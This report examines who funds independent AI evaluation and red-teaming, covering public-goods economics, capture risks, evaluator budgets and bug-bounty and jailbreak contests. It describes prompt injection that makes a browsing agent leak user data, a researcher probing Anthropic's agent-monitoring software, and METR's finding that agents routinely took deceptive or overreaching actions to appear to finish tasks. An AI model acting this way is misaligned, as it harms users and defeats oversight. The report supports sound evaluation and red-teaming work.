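# Who pays for independent AI evaluation, red-teaming and deepfake detection

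## What has to be paid for, and why the market pays for too little of it

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by organisations that did not build them. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test their own models before release and mostly decide what to publish about the results. Outside evaluators check that work and look for what it missed. They need skilled staff, computing power and access to the models. Foundations, governments, industry associations and the developers themselves each pay part of the cost. Who pays greatly affects how long an evaluator survives and what it is willing to publish.

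### The work and the people who rely on it

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. FrontierMath, for example, is a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure the mathematical ability of frontier models. A tester gives a model the problems, counts the correct answers and compares the score with those of other models.

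Red-teaming is less orderly. Testers try to make a system fail or misbehave so they can find its weaknesses before someone else does. They might spend weeks coaxing a chatbot into writing messages that manipulate a vulnerable person. Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises donors, reports that work on manipulation has already reduced the rate at which Google's Gemini complied with requests on the topics concerned by more than 50 percentage points. It also describes a grant for FAR.AI, a research group, to develop manipulation tests for the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under Europe's AI Act.

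Synthetic-media detection means judging whether AI made or altered an image, recording, video or text. Suppose that two days before an election, a local radio station receives a recording in which a candidate seems to admit taking bribes. The station has no sound laboratory, so it needs someone with the right software and experience to decide within hours whether the voice is real. Voters across the district benefit from a correct answer even if they never listen to the station.

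Developers adjust their training in response to test scores, buyers use them to choose models, investors and journalists follow them, and regulators watch them for signs of trouble, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Buyers rely on scores because they cannot assess a model's abilities directly. Governments also want these results. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

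Legislators have begun to require outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois statute, SB 315, under which large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Insurers would probably demand outside testing too if they could, but an article in Fortune (2026) argued that a market for insuring frontier AI risk is hard to start because insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks.

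### Public goods and free-riding

Many people want test results, but they don't buy many tests because published results are a public good. Once a report is online, one more reader takes nothing away from the others, and the evaluator cannot easily keep the result from people who never paid. Textbooks such as *Public Goods* call goods with these two features nonrivalrous and nonexcludable, and give national defence as the standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry, whether a government or a private firm supplies a good has little to do with whether it is a public good. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) asked how far the same framework fits AI safety as a whole, comparing it with climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

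Suppose ten insurers want to know how easily criminals could use a certain AI model to break into company networks. A thorough test costs $100,000, and each insurer would gain $30,000 from the result by pricing its policies better. Together they would gain $300,000, so the test is well worth running, but no single insurer will spend $100,000 to gain $30,000.

They could split the bill at $10,000 each and come out $20,000 ahead apiece. Now suppose the testers can do more or less work depending on how much money comes in, so that every dollar spent is worth 30 cents to each of the ten. One insurer, deciding whether to put in its $10,000, faces these outcomes:

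| | The other nine pay | The other nine do not |
|---|---|---|
| It pays $10,000 | gains $20,000 | loses $7,000 |
| It pays nothing | gains $27,000 | gains nothing |

This insurer is $7,000 better off keeping its money, whatever the other nine do. The same is true for each of them, so all ten keep their money and nobody runs the test. This is the free-rider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* describes two forms of it. In one, nobody produces the good. In the other, a few people pay and the rest benefit, so too little is produced. AI evaluation has some of both, because a handful of donors and governments pay for tests whose results everyone reads, while other tests never happen.

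The insurers can sometimes escape this trap. If the test were all-or-nothing and the other nine had already put in $90,000, the tenth would pay the last $10,000 because the test would not happen otherwise. Ten firms that know each other can sometimes reach this point with binding pledges, but each still has a reason to hold out. Four insurers could cover the whole cost at $25,000 each and still gain $5,000 apiece, and every insurer would rather be one of the six that pay nothing. Larger groups do much worse. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot. AI evaluations have millions of users, most of whom would gain a few dollars each.

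An evaluator can try to fund its work by keeping its results private and selling them to subscribers. This works for some services, such as detection software that newsrooms subscribe to. But once a newsroom announces that a recording is fake, everyone else learns the verdict for free, and a safety finding that only subscribers can read does little for the public it concerns. Charity currently covers part of the funding gap. A proposal for a pooled industry fund, published by Tech Policy Press, is based on the premise that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation at the scale needed.

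### The developer as payer

One beneficiary, the developer, gains more than the test costs. If it can tell customers and regulators that outsiders checked its model, it may recover the $100,000 many times over, and it needs no help from other payers. It also has the model, the logs and the technical staff who can answer questions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, lists more confidence in safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessment.

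But most of this gain depends on the test result. A favourable report helps sell the model, while an unfavourable one may delay a launch or draw a regulator's attention. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a working paper from Oxford, lists conflicts of interest among the main challenges when companies assess their own models. Hiring an outside evaluator does not remove the conflict. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have conflicts of their own when they take money from, or sell services to, the companies they evaluate.

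AI developers have good commercial reasons to pay testers to look for dangerous flaws, since they would much rather learn of one from a tester than from a newspaper. But they have little reason to pay testers to publish unfavorable findings. Left alone, the market should therefore supply a fair amount of private criticism and public praise, but very little of the public criticism that buyers, insurers and voters most need.

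FrontierMath shows that this pressure affects even a test with no obvious safety stakes. Writing many hard problems is expensive, and Epoch AI approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has access to the statements and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI held back. This doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the questions, but one of the companies being compared owned most of them, and Epoch AI had to rely heavily on the 50 withheld questions to persuade outsiders that the scores were fair.

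Funding is one of several ways developers control evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice in which frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. Outsiders usually take part when a company invites or hires them, and in both cases the company sets the terms.

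### How a checking body comes to serve those it checks

A checking body is captured when it serves the interests of the companies it checks. The term comes from the study of government regulators, where scholars often use it more strictly. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count only cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. By their standard, anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in a way that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused much of that shift.

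The broad definition of capture leaves out intent. This hardly matters to someone who relies on a test report, because an overly lenient report misleads its readers just as badly if the evaluator softened it unasked. But leaving out intent makes the accusation of capture too easy to make, and the strict definition, which requires intent, is a useful corrective. Carpenter and Moss retell the story of Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who in 1892 advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". His letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though people have cited it ever since as proof that they did.

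Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation without eliminating it. They suspect that weak capture is common. Similarly, an evaluator that takes some money from developers may still be worth having, depending on how much that money reduces the benefit of its work.

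The ties take four main forms. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes versions of all four among American bank regulators before 2008.

- **Money.** The Office of Thrift Supervision collected fees from the banks it supervised, and in Kwak's account seems to have courted them with the promise of lax regulation. An evaluator that lives on developers' contracts has a similar reason to please.
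- **Access.** Regulators often depend on companies for information and lack the means to doubt it. An AI evaluator may depend on a developer for the model itself. Researchers in that position face implicit pressure to avoid findings that could cost them future access, according to work by Meredith Whittaker that Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues draw on in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).
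- **Staff.** An official who hopes for a better-paid job in the industry has a reason to be agreeable now, and so does a tester who hopes to join a developer.
- **Shared outlook.** People who spend their days together come to see problems the same way. Kwak's main argument is that many regulators sincerely believed financial deregulation served the public, partly because of whom they listened to.

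Evaluators can share an outlook with their funders as well as with developers. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points to a substantial overlap between evaluation organisations and the community that campaigns for AI safety policy, and attributes it to safety-minded funding. Those funders pay for useful tests of distant risks that commercial clients would not order, but they may also lead evaluators to look hard for some dangers and overlook others. Kalkar and colleagues therefore warn of ideological capture as well as capture by industry.

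### Two tests for any arrangement

One test of a funding arrangement is whether the money will last, because evaluation is an ongoing expense. A finding applies to one version of a model, and Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators review the finding whenever an updated version is released. An evaluator that closes after eighteen months leaves behind reports on models that few people still use.

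It also matters whether the evaluator can publish an unfavourable finding and still receive the next payment, because any organisation can publish one damning report if it is willing to lose the client.

An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other. A university team on a one-year grant may be free to write whatever it likes but disband when the grant ends. A firm with a ten-year contract that lets the developer veto publication will be around for a decade, but outsiders will learn little from its work.

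Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as the freedom to make judgements and communicate findings. They treat this freedom as necessary, along with the practical ability to run and repeat tests and an institution that can keep going. Steady funding does not guarantee the practical ability. In a 2025 joint exercise among national AI safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found no documented case of it running the models itself.

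### Who runs and funds evaluations today

Much of the evidence on who does the testing comes from system cards, which developers write and publish alongside new AI systems. A system card describes the system's intended use, limitations and test results. Cards differ from company to company. Customers and officials commonly rely on the reported results instead of running their own tests.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% (about 353) were internal, which leaves roughly 166 by outsiders, or a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help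 to evaluate.

The same small set of foundations, companies and governments funds these evaluators. The researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This is a worry on both tests, because several evaluators may lose income in the same year if one large funder changes its priorities, and an evaluator that offends one funder has few others to turn to. The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, plus a few government agencies.

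The ICML study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it misses anonymous donors and undisclosed consultancy contracts. Developers also choose what goes into their cards, so the 519 would not include an unflattering outside study that a company left out of its card. The total doesn't reflect the size of each evaluation either, since an afternoon's automated run and two months of red-teaming may each add one to it.

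*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their models against 248 sources published after release, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. Each was scored from zero (no evaluation) to three (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental cost and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

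Part of that gap probably comes from how the two samples were chosen. The researchers searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper got in because it evaluated something, whereas developers scored zero wherever they reported nothing. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not how good the test was. But one would expect a payer with little to gain from publishing to report nothing. In the study's ten interviews, one person from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". Another said environmental figures were missing because companies didn't want to look bad. Developers evidently knew how to report those figures, since they had done so more fully until late 2023.

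More money for third parties would not fill every gap. Only 8.06% of developers' reports gave any information on data and moderation labour, and third parties had published almost nothing on it, because they cannot find out how many people a company employed, in which countries and on what tasks unless the company tells them. Third parties also focus on well-known models. They evaluated American models most, followed by Chinese models, and gave less widely used models far less scrutiny.

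## Working out what an independent evaluator costs

More money would let outside evaluators test many models and risks that nobody tests now. How much more they need depends mainly on staff pay. Their other large costs are fees for running the models and wages for human experts who attempt the same tasks as the models for comparison.

### Staff

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools), is a useful example because its tax return is public. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists income of $13.6 million, nearly all of it donations, and spending of $8.2 million for the year ending December 2024. Half of that spending, $4.1 million, went on salaries, not counting benefits, payroll taxes and contractors. Six of the people whose pay is listed also received between $52,000 and $94,000 each from a related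 organisation.

Those figures are a poor guide to what a similar body would cost today. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a 2026 job advertisement, offers base pay of $286,000 to $503,000 for people who run models on tasks, check the results and write them up. An older METR advertisement for research engineers offered $180,000 to $420,000. METR's website now lists 25 technical staff, not counting the leadership. Even at the bottom of the new range, their base pay would total $7.15 million, nearly as much as METR's entire spending in 2024.

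METR pays this much because it hires from the same pool as the developers. In an appeal to donors, METR said that the size of its team was the main limit on its research, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made recruiting depend partly on fundraising. METR had reason to say this when asking for money, but its advertised salaries support the claim. Its *Careers* page describes base salaries as competitive with those of top AI developers. Developers can also offer shares, which a non-profit cannot.

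### Running the models

Developers charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long. *TraceBench* (2026) lists $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.6, and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. At those prices, a short question and answer costs a few cents at most. An agent costs far more to run because it rereads much of its earlier work at each step.

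Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for whole tests. Princeton researchers ran nine models through nine sets of agent tasks for about $40,000, which came to less than $2 for each of the 21,730 attempts. Costs varied widely. One pass through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 a pass. Such tests are still expensive with newer models. In *Video2World* (2026), which tests coding agents on 222 tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 each cost about $14 per attempt.

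A single run is also weak evidence of an agent's reliability. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded 60% of the time on one try but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed on all eight tries. Anyone deciding whether to trust an agent with real work needs the second number. Eight tries cost eight times as much as one, which would have brought the cost of the Princeton exercise to about $320,000. Its organisers have since paused adding new models while they work on reliability.

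Evaluators can save money by dropping tasks that add little information. On question-and-answer tests, they can cut computing by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5. The reduced tests preserve only the ranking, which isn't enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a bank's network.

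These sums are small for a developer but large for a university department. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that rising prices make independent testing unaffordable for academics and favour private firms, which publish only part of what they learn. Some academics find cheaper ways to test. *FutureSim* (2026) ran its most expensive models through ordinary subscriptions at about $220 a month each, and estimated that paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. This works only while developers keep selling subscriptions on those terms.

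### Human comparison groups

If a model completes 40% of a set of programming tasks, that means little unless you know how hard the tasks are. To measure the difficulty, METR pays skilled people to do the same tasks and times them. An evaluator that does this pays for more hours than it can use. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR started with about 460 human attempts and kept 286, after removing failures, attempts with problems such as forbidden use of AI, and attempts at tasks outside the set it was studying.

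Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do it, because many would have to leave their jobs for a month. Paying less makes recruiting harder. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour in a separate study of how much AI speeds up programmers, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the lower rate had affected who took part. At $150 an hour, three attempts at the 160-hour task would cost $72,000.

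Specialists also need time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares how well AI systems and human experts design experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the task began. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) reports that experts who wrote and checked graduate-level science questions were paid $100 an hour. At that rate, the reading alone would cost $9,600 to $38,400 for all 24 experts.

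An evaluator can reuse a human result for every later model, as long as the task remains hard enough to be worth setting.

### Longer tasks cost more on every line

An evaluator has to keep buying harder tasks, or it soon cannot tell how capable the best models are. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the length of task a model could complete, measured in human working time, had been doubling every six or seven months. He notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

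Longer tasks also use more tokens. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, compared the time people need for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. The token counts rose with human time, but varied a lot. In a related cybersecurity study, AISI found that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before.

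An evaluator short of money therefore tends to underestimate how dangerous a model is. If it stops an agent early to save tokens, the agent fails tasks it could have finished. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Falling prices offset part of this. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Most of that saving goes to people who are satisfied with last year's performance. An evaluator saves less because it needs the newest model working at its best. Even so, the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from $15 to $5 per million input tokens between versions 4.1 and 4.6.

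### What an evaluator pays for once

Some of the spending comes mostly at the start, when a new body has to fit out secure rooms and computers, write its first tasks and set up software to run them. It can save on the software by using Hawk, a system for running evaluations at scale that METR has released for anyone to use. The body also has to replace its tasks regularly.

An evaluator needs some legal work at the start and more with each new agreement. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), METR researchers studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with confidential information about how the companies used them. One researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. An evaluator that wants such access needs lawyers to settle what its staff may see, how they must protect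 it and what they may publish. It can reuse much of the first contract with a developer in the second.

An evaluator has to pay for tokens, analysis and publication again with every model. Analysis takes a lot of staff time because someone has to check whether agents cheated on the tasks they appear to have completed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to. Staff must then write up the findings, often in separate versions for regulators and the public.

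### A worked budget

This estimate is for an independent evaluator with 30 technical staff that tests eight models a year. Every figure below is an illustrative assumption, though published prices guided several of them.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 30 people at $250,000 | $7.50 million |
| Other staff | 10 people at $150,000 | $1.50 million |
| Benefits, payroll taxes, recruiting | 25% of salaries | $2.25 million |
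| Model tokens | $300,000 per model | $2.40 million |
| Rented computing | One flat sum | $0.60 million |
| Human comparison groups | 40 new tasks at $10,000 | $0.40 million |
| Offices and secure facilities | $30,000 per employee | $1.20 million |
| Legal work and insurance | One flat sum | $0.40 million |
| Publication and travel | One flat sum | $0.20 million |
| **Total** | | **$16.45 million** |

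Setting the body up might add another $1.5 million in the first year.

The salary of $250,000 is close to what the better-paid technical staff on METR's 2024 return received. The token estimate assumes that each model attempts 250 ordinary tasks eight times at $20 an attempt, for $40,000, and ten long research tasks eight times at $2,000 an attempt, for $160,000. Failed runs and trial runs add another 50%. The $2,000 is modest, since METR allowed up to $10,000 per run, including computing, when it set agents to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Even so, the ten long tasks account for four-fifths of the token spending.

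The sum for rented computing is $600,000, the size of a computing grant that Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists for July 2026. The estimate for each human comparison covers five attempts at a 16-hour task, at $100 an hour, plus $2,000 for recruiting and checking.

Excluding tokens, computing and human comparisons, the budget comes to about $326,000 per employee. As a rough check, this is close to the $317,000 per employee at Forethought, a research non-profit whose *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff.

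The total changes considerably with three of the assumptions. Matching the developers' pay here means a base salary of $400,000 for technical staff, near the middle of METR's advertised range. Tasks four times longer are assumed to need four times the spending on tokens, computing and human comparisons.

| Case | Total per year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | $16.45 million | |
| Free tokens | $14.05 million | −15% |
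| Technical pay matches developers' | $22.08 million | +34% |
| Tasks four times longer | $26.65 million | +62% |
| Longer tasks and matching pay | $32.28 million | +96% |
| Longer tasks, matching pay, free tokens | $22.68 million | +38% |

Free tokens save $2.4 million in the starting case and $9.6 million once the tasks are longer. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens from them, and such gifts become harder to give up as tasks lengthen. If token prices fell by two-thirds while tasks grew fourfold, the body would need $20.25 million at the original salaries, rather than the $26.65 million it would need if token prices stayed the same.

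The evaluator could also keep its budget fixed and test fewer models. METR says on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure some models late and skip others.

### Funding a staff and buying a test

About two-thirds of the starting budget goes on staff, whose salaries are due whether or not a developer releases a model that month. A good engineer with an offer from a developer is unlikely to choose an evaluator that can promise only a year's work. Keeping the staff of 40 for three years would cost about $34 million, excluding tokens. Reserves help cover gaps between grants. METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, about eight months of spending at that year's rate.

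A single test is much cheaper. Suppose four of the technical staff spend six weeks testing one model with existing tasks. Their time costs about $220,000, including a share of rent, legal costs and other staff's salaries, and the tokens cost $200,000, for a total of about $420,000. An insurer with one question about one model could sensibly pay for just that test.

But eight such sales would bring in only $3.4 million, about a fifth of the yearly budget. The rest of the budget pays for new tasks, better methods and keeping staff on until the next model comes out. An evaluator could cover its whole budget by charging about $2 million a test, but few buyers other than the developers could afford that. A funder that wants the evaluator to exist next year, and to have options besides selling to the companies it tests, has to commit to funding its payroll for several years.

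## Paying per finding: bug bounties and prize contests

In a bug bounty, a company makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. It doesn't have to keep them on its payroll, and those who find nothing aren't paid for their time. A prize contest also pays for findings, but it lasts a few weeks and has a fixed pot. Software companies have run bounties for more than a decade, and AI developers have adapted them to search for weaknesses in their models.

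### From scope to disclosure

Suppose a researcher notices that text hidden on a web page can make OpenAI's browsing agent leak a user's private information, an attack called prompt injection. She first checks the scope, the list of flaws the company will pay for. OpenAI's public programme, launched in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026), covers such attacks if they work at least half the time. She also checks the access rules, which require her to apply to take part and to respect other companies' terms when her tests involve their tools.

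The researcher submits a report. HackerOne, a platform that handles bounties for many companies, asks in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* for either a detailed description with reproducible steps or a working demonstration. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw and checking that it is new and in scope. At OpenAI, a safety team and a security team share this job and sometimes pass reports to each other.

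If the flaw is real, the company grades its severity, which usually determines the payment. GitHub (2026), which hosts programmers' code, now pays members of the public $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. After the company fixes the flaw, the researcher may describe it publicly if the terms allow.

The company whose product has the flaw makes almost every decision in the process. A researcher who thinks a flaw rated "low" is "critical" can dispute the rating, but she has to argue with the company that would pay her $9,750 more if it agreed.

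### Who runs the bounty

Some companies receive and judge reports themselves. Others use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which supplies researchers, tracks the quality of their past reports, and passes on the client's payments. A platform makes a bounty easier to run but no more independent, since the client still sets the scope and pays the rewards.

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, pools money from several companies to find flaws in open-source software that they all use and none of them owns. To address the free-rider problem, the scheme made contributing cheap and automatic. HackerOne (2021) invited its customers to contribute 1% to 10% of what they already spent on bounties, and named Elastic, Facebook, Figma, GitHub, Shopify and TikTok as partners. In an example from the Internet Bug Bounty's slides, a partner that normally pays $5,000 for a critical flaw and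 contributes at 10% adds $500 to the reward for each one found in the shared software. Ten such partners would produce a reward of $5,000, of which the finder gets $4,000 and the volunteers who maintain the software get $1,000. The scheme paid only the first person to report a flaw, and only after the volunteers had fixed and announced it.

The pool paid small sums, but some projects had no other money for rewards. HackerOne counted $900,000 paid for more than 1,000 flaws between 2013 and 2021, an average of less than $900 each. The total had passed $1.5 million by the spring of 2026, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts*. When the pool stopped taking submissions in March 2026, the volunteers behind Node.js, software that runs many websites, had to stop paying too because they had no budget of their own for rewards, according to their post *Security Bug Bounty Program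 Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

### Bounties and contests for AI models

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, but the company pays for some of them through private programmes. The highest-paying programme covers biology. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the company made that programme permanent and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that defeats its whole set of biosafety questions. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if OpenAI accepts them. The public therefore hears of a successful attack only if OpenAI chooses to report it or the agreement lets the winner do so. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement of the public safety bounty whether participants may publish.

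Conventional security flaws can earn much more. OpenAI offers a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional flaw in its software, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). At Google, AI flaws accounted for $890,000 of the $17.1 million paid in 2025, about 5%, according to heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. Google also invites selected researchers to paid bug-hunting events that last a few days. One event in Tokyo, devoted to AI, produced more than 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, and $400,000 in rewards, according to heise.

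The largest public contests run on the Arena, a website owned by Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a prompt-injection contest that ran until early November, with $300,000 in prizes funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants attack models in simulated environments with the models' safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models with the safeguards off.

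In the first contest, in 2024, contestants usually broke even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking today's agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has to work hard to keep the Arena's online community at about 15,000 members. If all of them entered and split the $300,000 equally, each would get $20.

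### What the researcher earns

Suppose a researcher spends 80 hours on OpenAI's biology challenge and has a 5% chance of success. At the old reward of $25,000, she would earn $1,250 on average, or about $16 an hour. The current reward doubles both figures. The table shows how much her expected earnings vary with her skill and the competition.

| Reward | Chance of being paid | Expected earnings | Per hour |
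|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 5% | $1,250 | $15.63 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $2,500 | $31.25 |
| $50,000, but a rival gets there first half the time | 2.5% | $1,250 | $15.63 |
| $50,000, for an exceptional researcher | 20% | $10,000 | $125.00 |

The rival matters because such rewards may go only to the first success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, offered its $25,000 on those terms. OpenAI could also choose to pay smaller sums for partial success, which would raise these figures a little. Even the exceptional researcher earns less than the bottom of METR's advertised range, about $143 an hour over a 2,000-hour year.

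Bounty work is also riskier than the averages suggest. If each attempt has a 5% chance of paying out, a researcher who makes ten has worked 800 hours, about five months, and still has a 60% chance of having earned nothing. People who can accept that risk mostly have another income, such as a salary or a student grant, or live somewhere cheap, while a specialist with a family and a mortgage will take the job at METR.

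This is a bargain for OpenAI. On the same assumptions, it pays $50,000 for each success, which takes outsiders 1,600 hours of work. At METR's lowest rate, those hours would cost about $229,000 in base pay alone.

### Permission to look

A bounty also gives researchers permission to test. Someone who probes a model outside any bounty may be breaking the developer's usage rules, and the developer could close their account or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that developers voluntarily promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbour) if the researchers act in good faith, work in the public interest and follow the established practices for reporting security flaws.

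Developers are reasonably worried, because a person testing whether a model will help make a weapon looks much like a person who wants the weapon, so somebody has to judge whether researchers are acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that this judgment should not be "at the sole discretion" of the company, as it then was at Meta and Anthropic. A company that decides alone can withdraw protection from a researcher who has embarrassed it.

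Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out that a flaw in a model also affects every company that builds products on it, and that nobody had settled whom the finder should tell. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, a scheme modelled on how software companies handle security reports. It includes fuller public documentation of each model, automatic checking of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that widens as people find new uses for a model.

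Experts disagreed about how far the software bug bounty model applies to AI. Casey Ellis, who founded Bugcrowd, thought finding flaws in AI was very similar to finding them in software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI, thought it was harder, because models behave unpredictably and it is difficult to say exactly what harm a flaw does or how it arises. Chowdhury seems right about biased or toxic answers. The law is another obstacle, because existing legal protections cover security testing and, as Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council noted, need to extend explicitly to testing for bias, discrimination and harmful outputs.

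### Machine-written reports

During 2025, AI let people write plausible bug reports with almost no effort. The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data that has many billions of installations and a handful of maintainers. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, received reports of nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and tried public shaming, which helped only a little, according to LWN, a news site for programmers. He ended curl's bug bounty on 1 February 2026.

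*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) found that the junk stopped after curl reopened for unpaid reports in March, even though reports came in at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all showed signs of AI, and most were now good. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the flood of junk. Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were also improving quickly. There is some evidence that money still attracted junk elsewhere. In March, submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks, and most were worthless, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

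Good reports were exhausting too. By May, Stenberg was getting more than one a day and spending almost all his working time on them. Each report takes hours to days of work, according to his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He also quotes a security vendor's example in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

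In July, curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month to rest. Stenberg (2026) counts the experiment among the project's best decisions in *What the bliss taught us*. The backlog they feared did not arrive, and the first week of August brought seven reports by Stenberg's count, one of them a real vulnerability. But by October the maintainers felt close to breaking point again. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that they began handling all but the most serious flaws in public so that others could share the work. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's AI scanner had reported one of the worst flaws found in curl for years, although no bounty was on offer.

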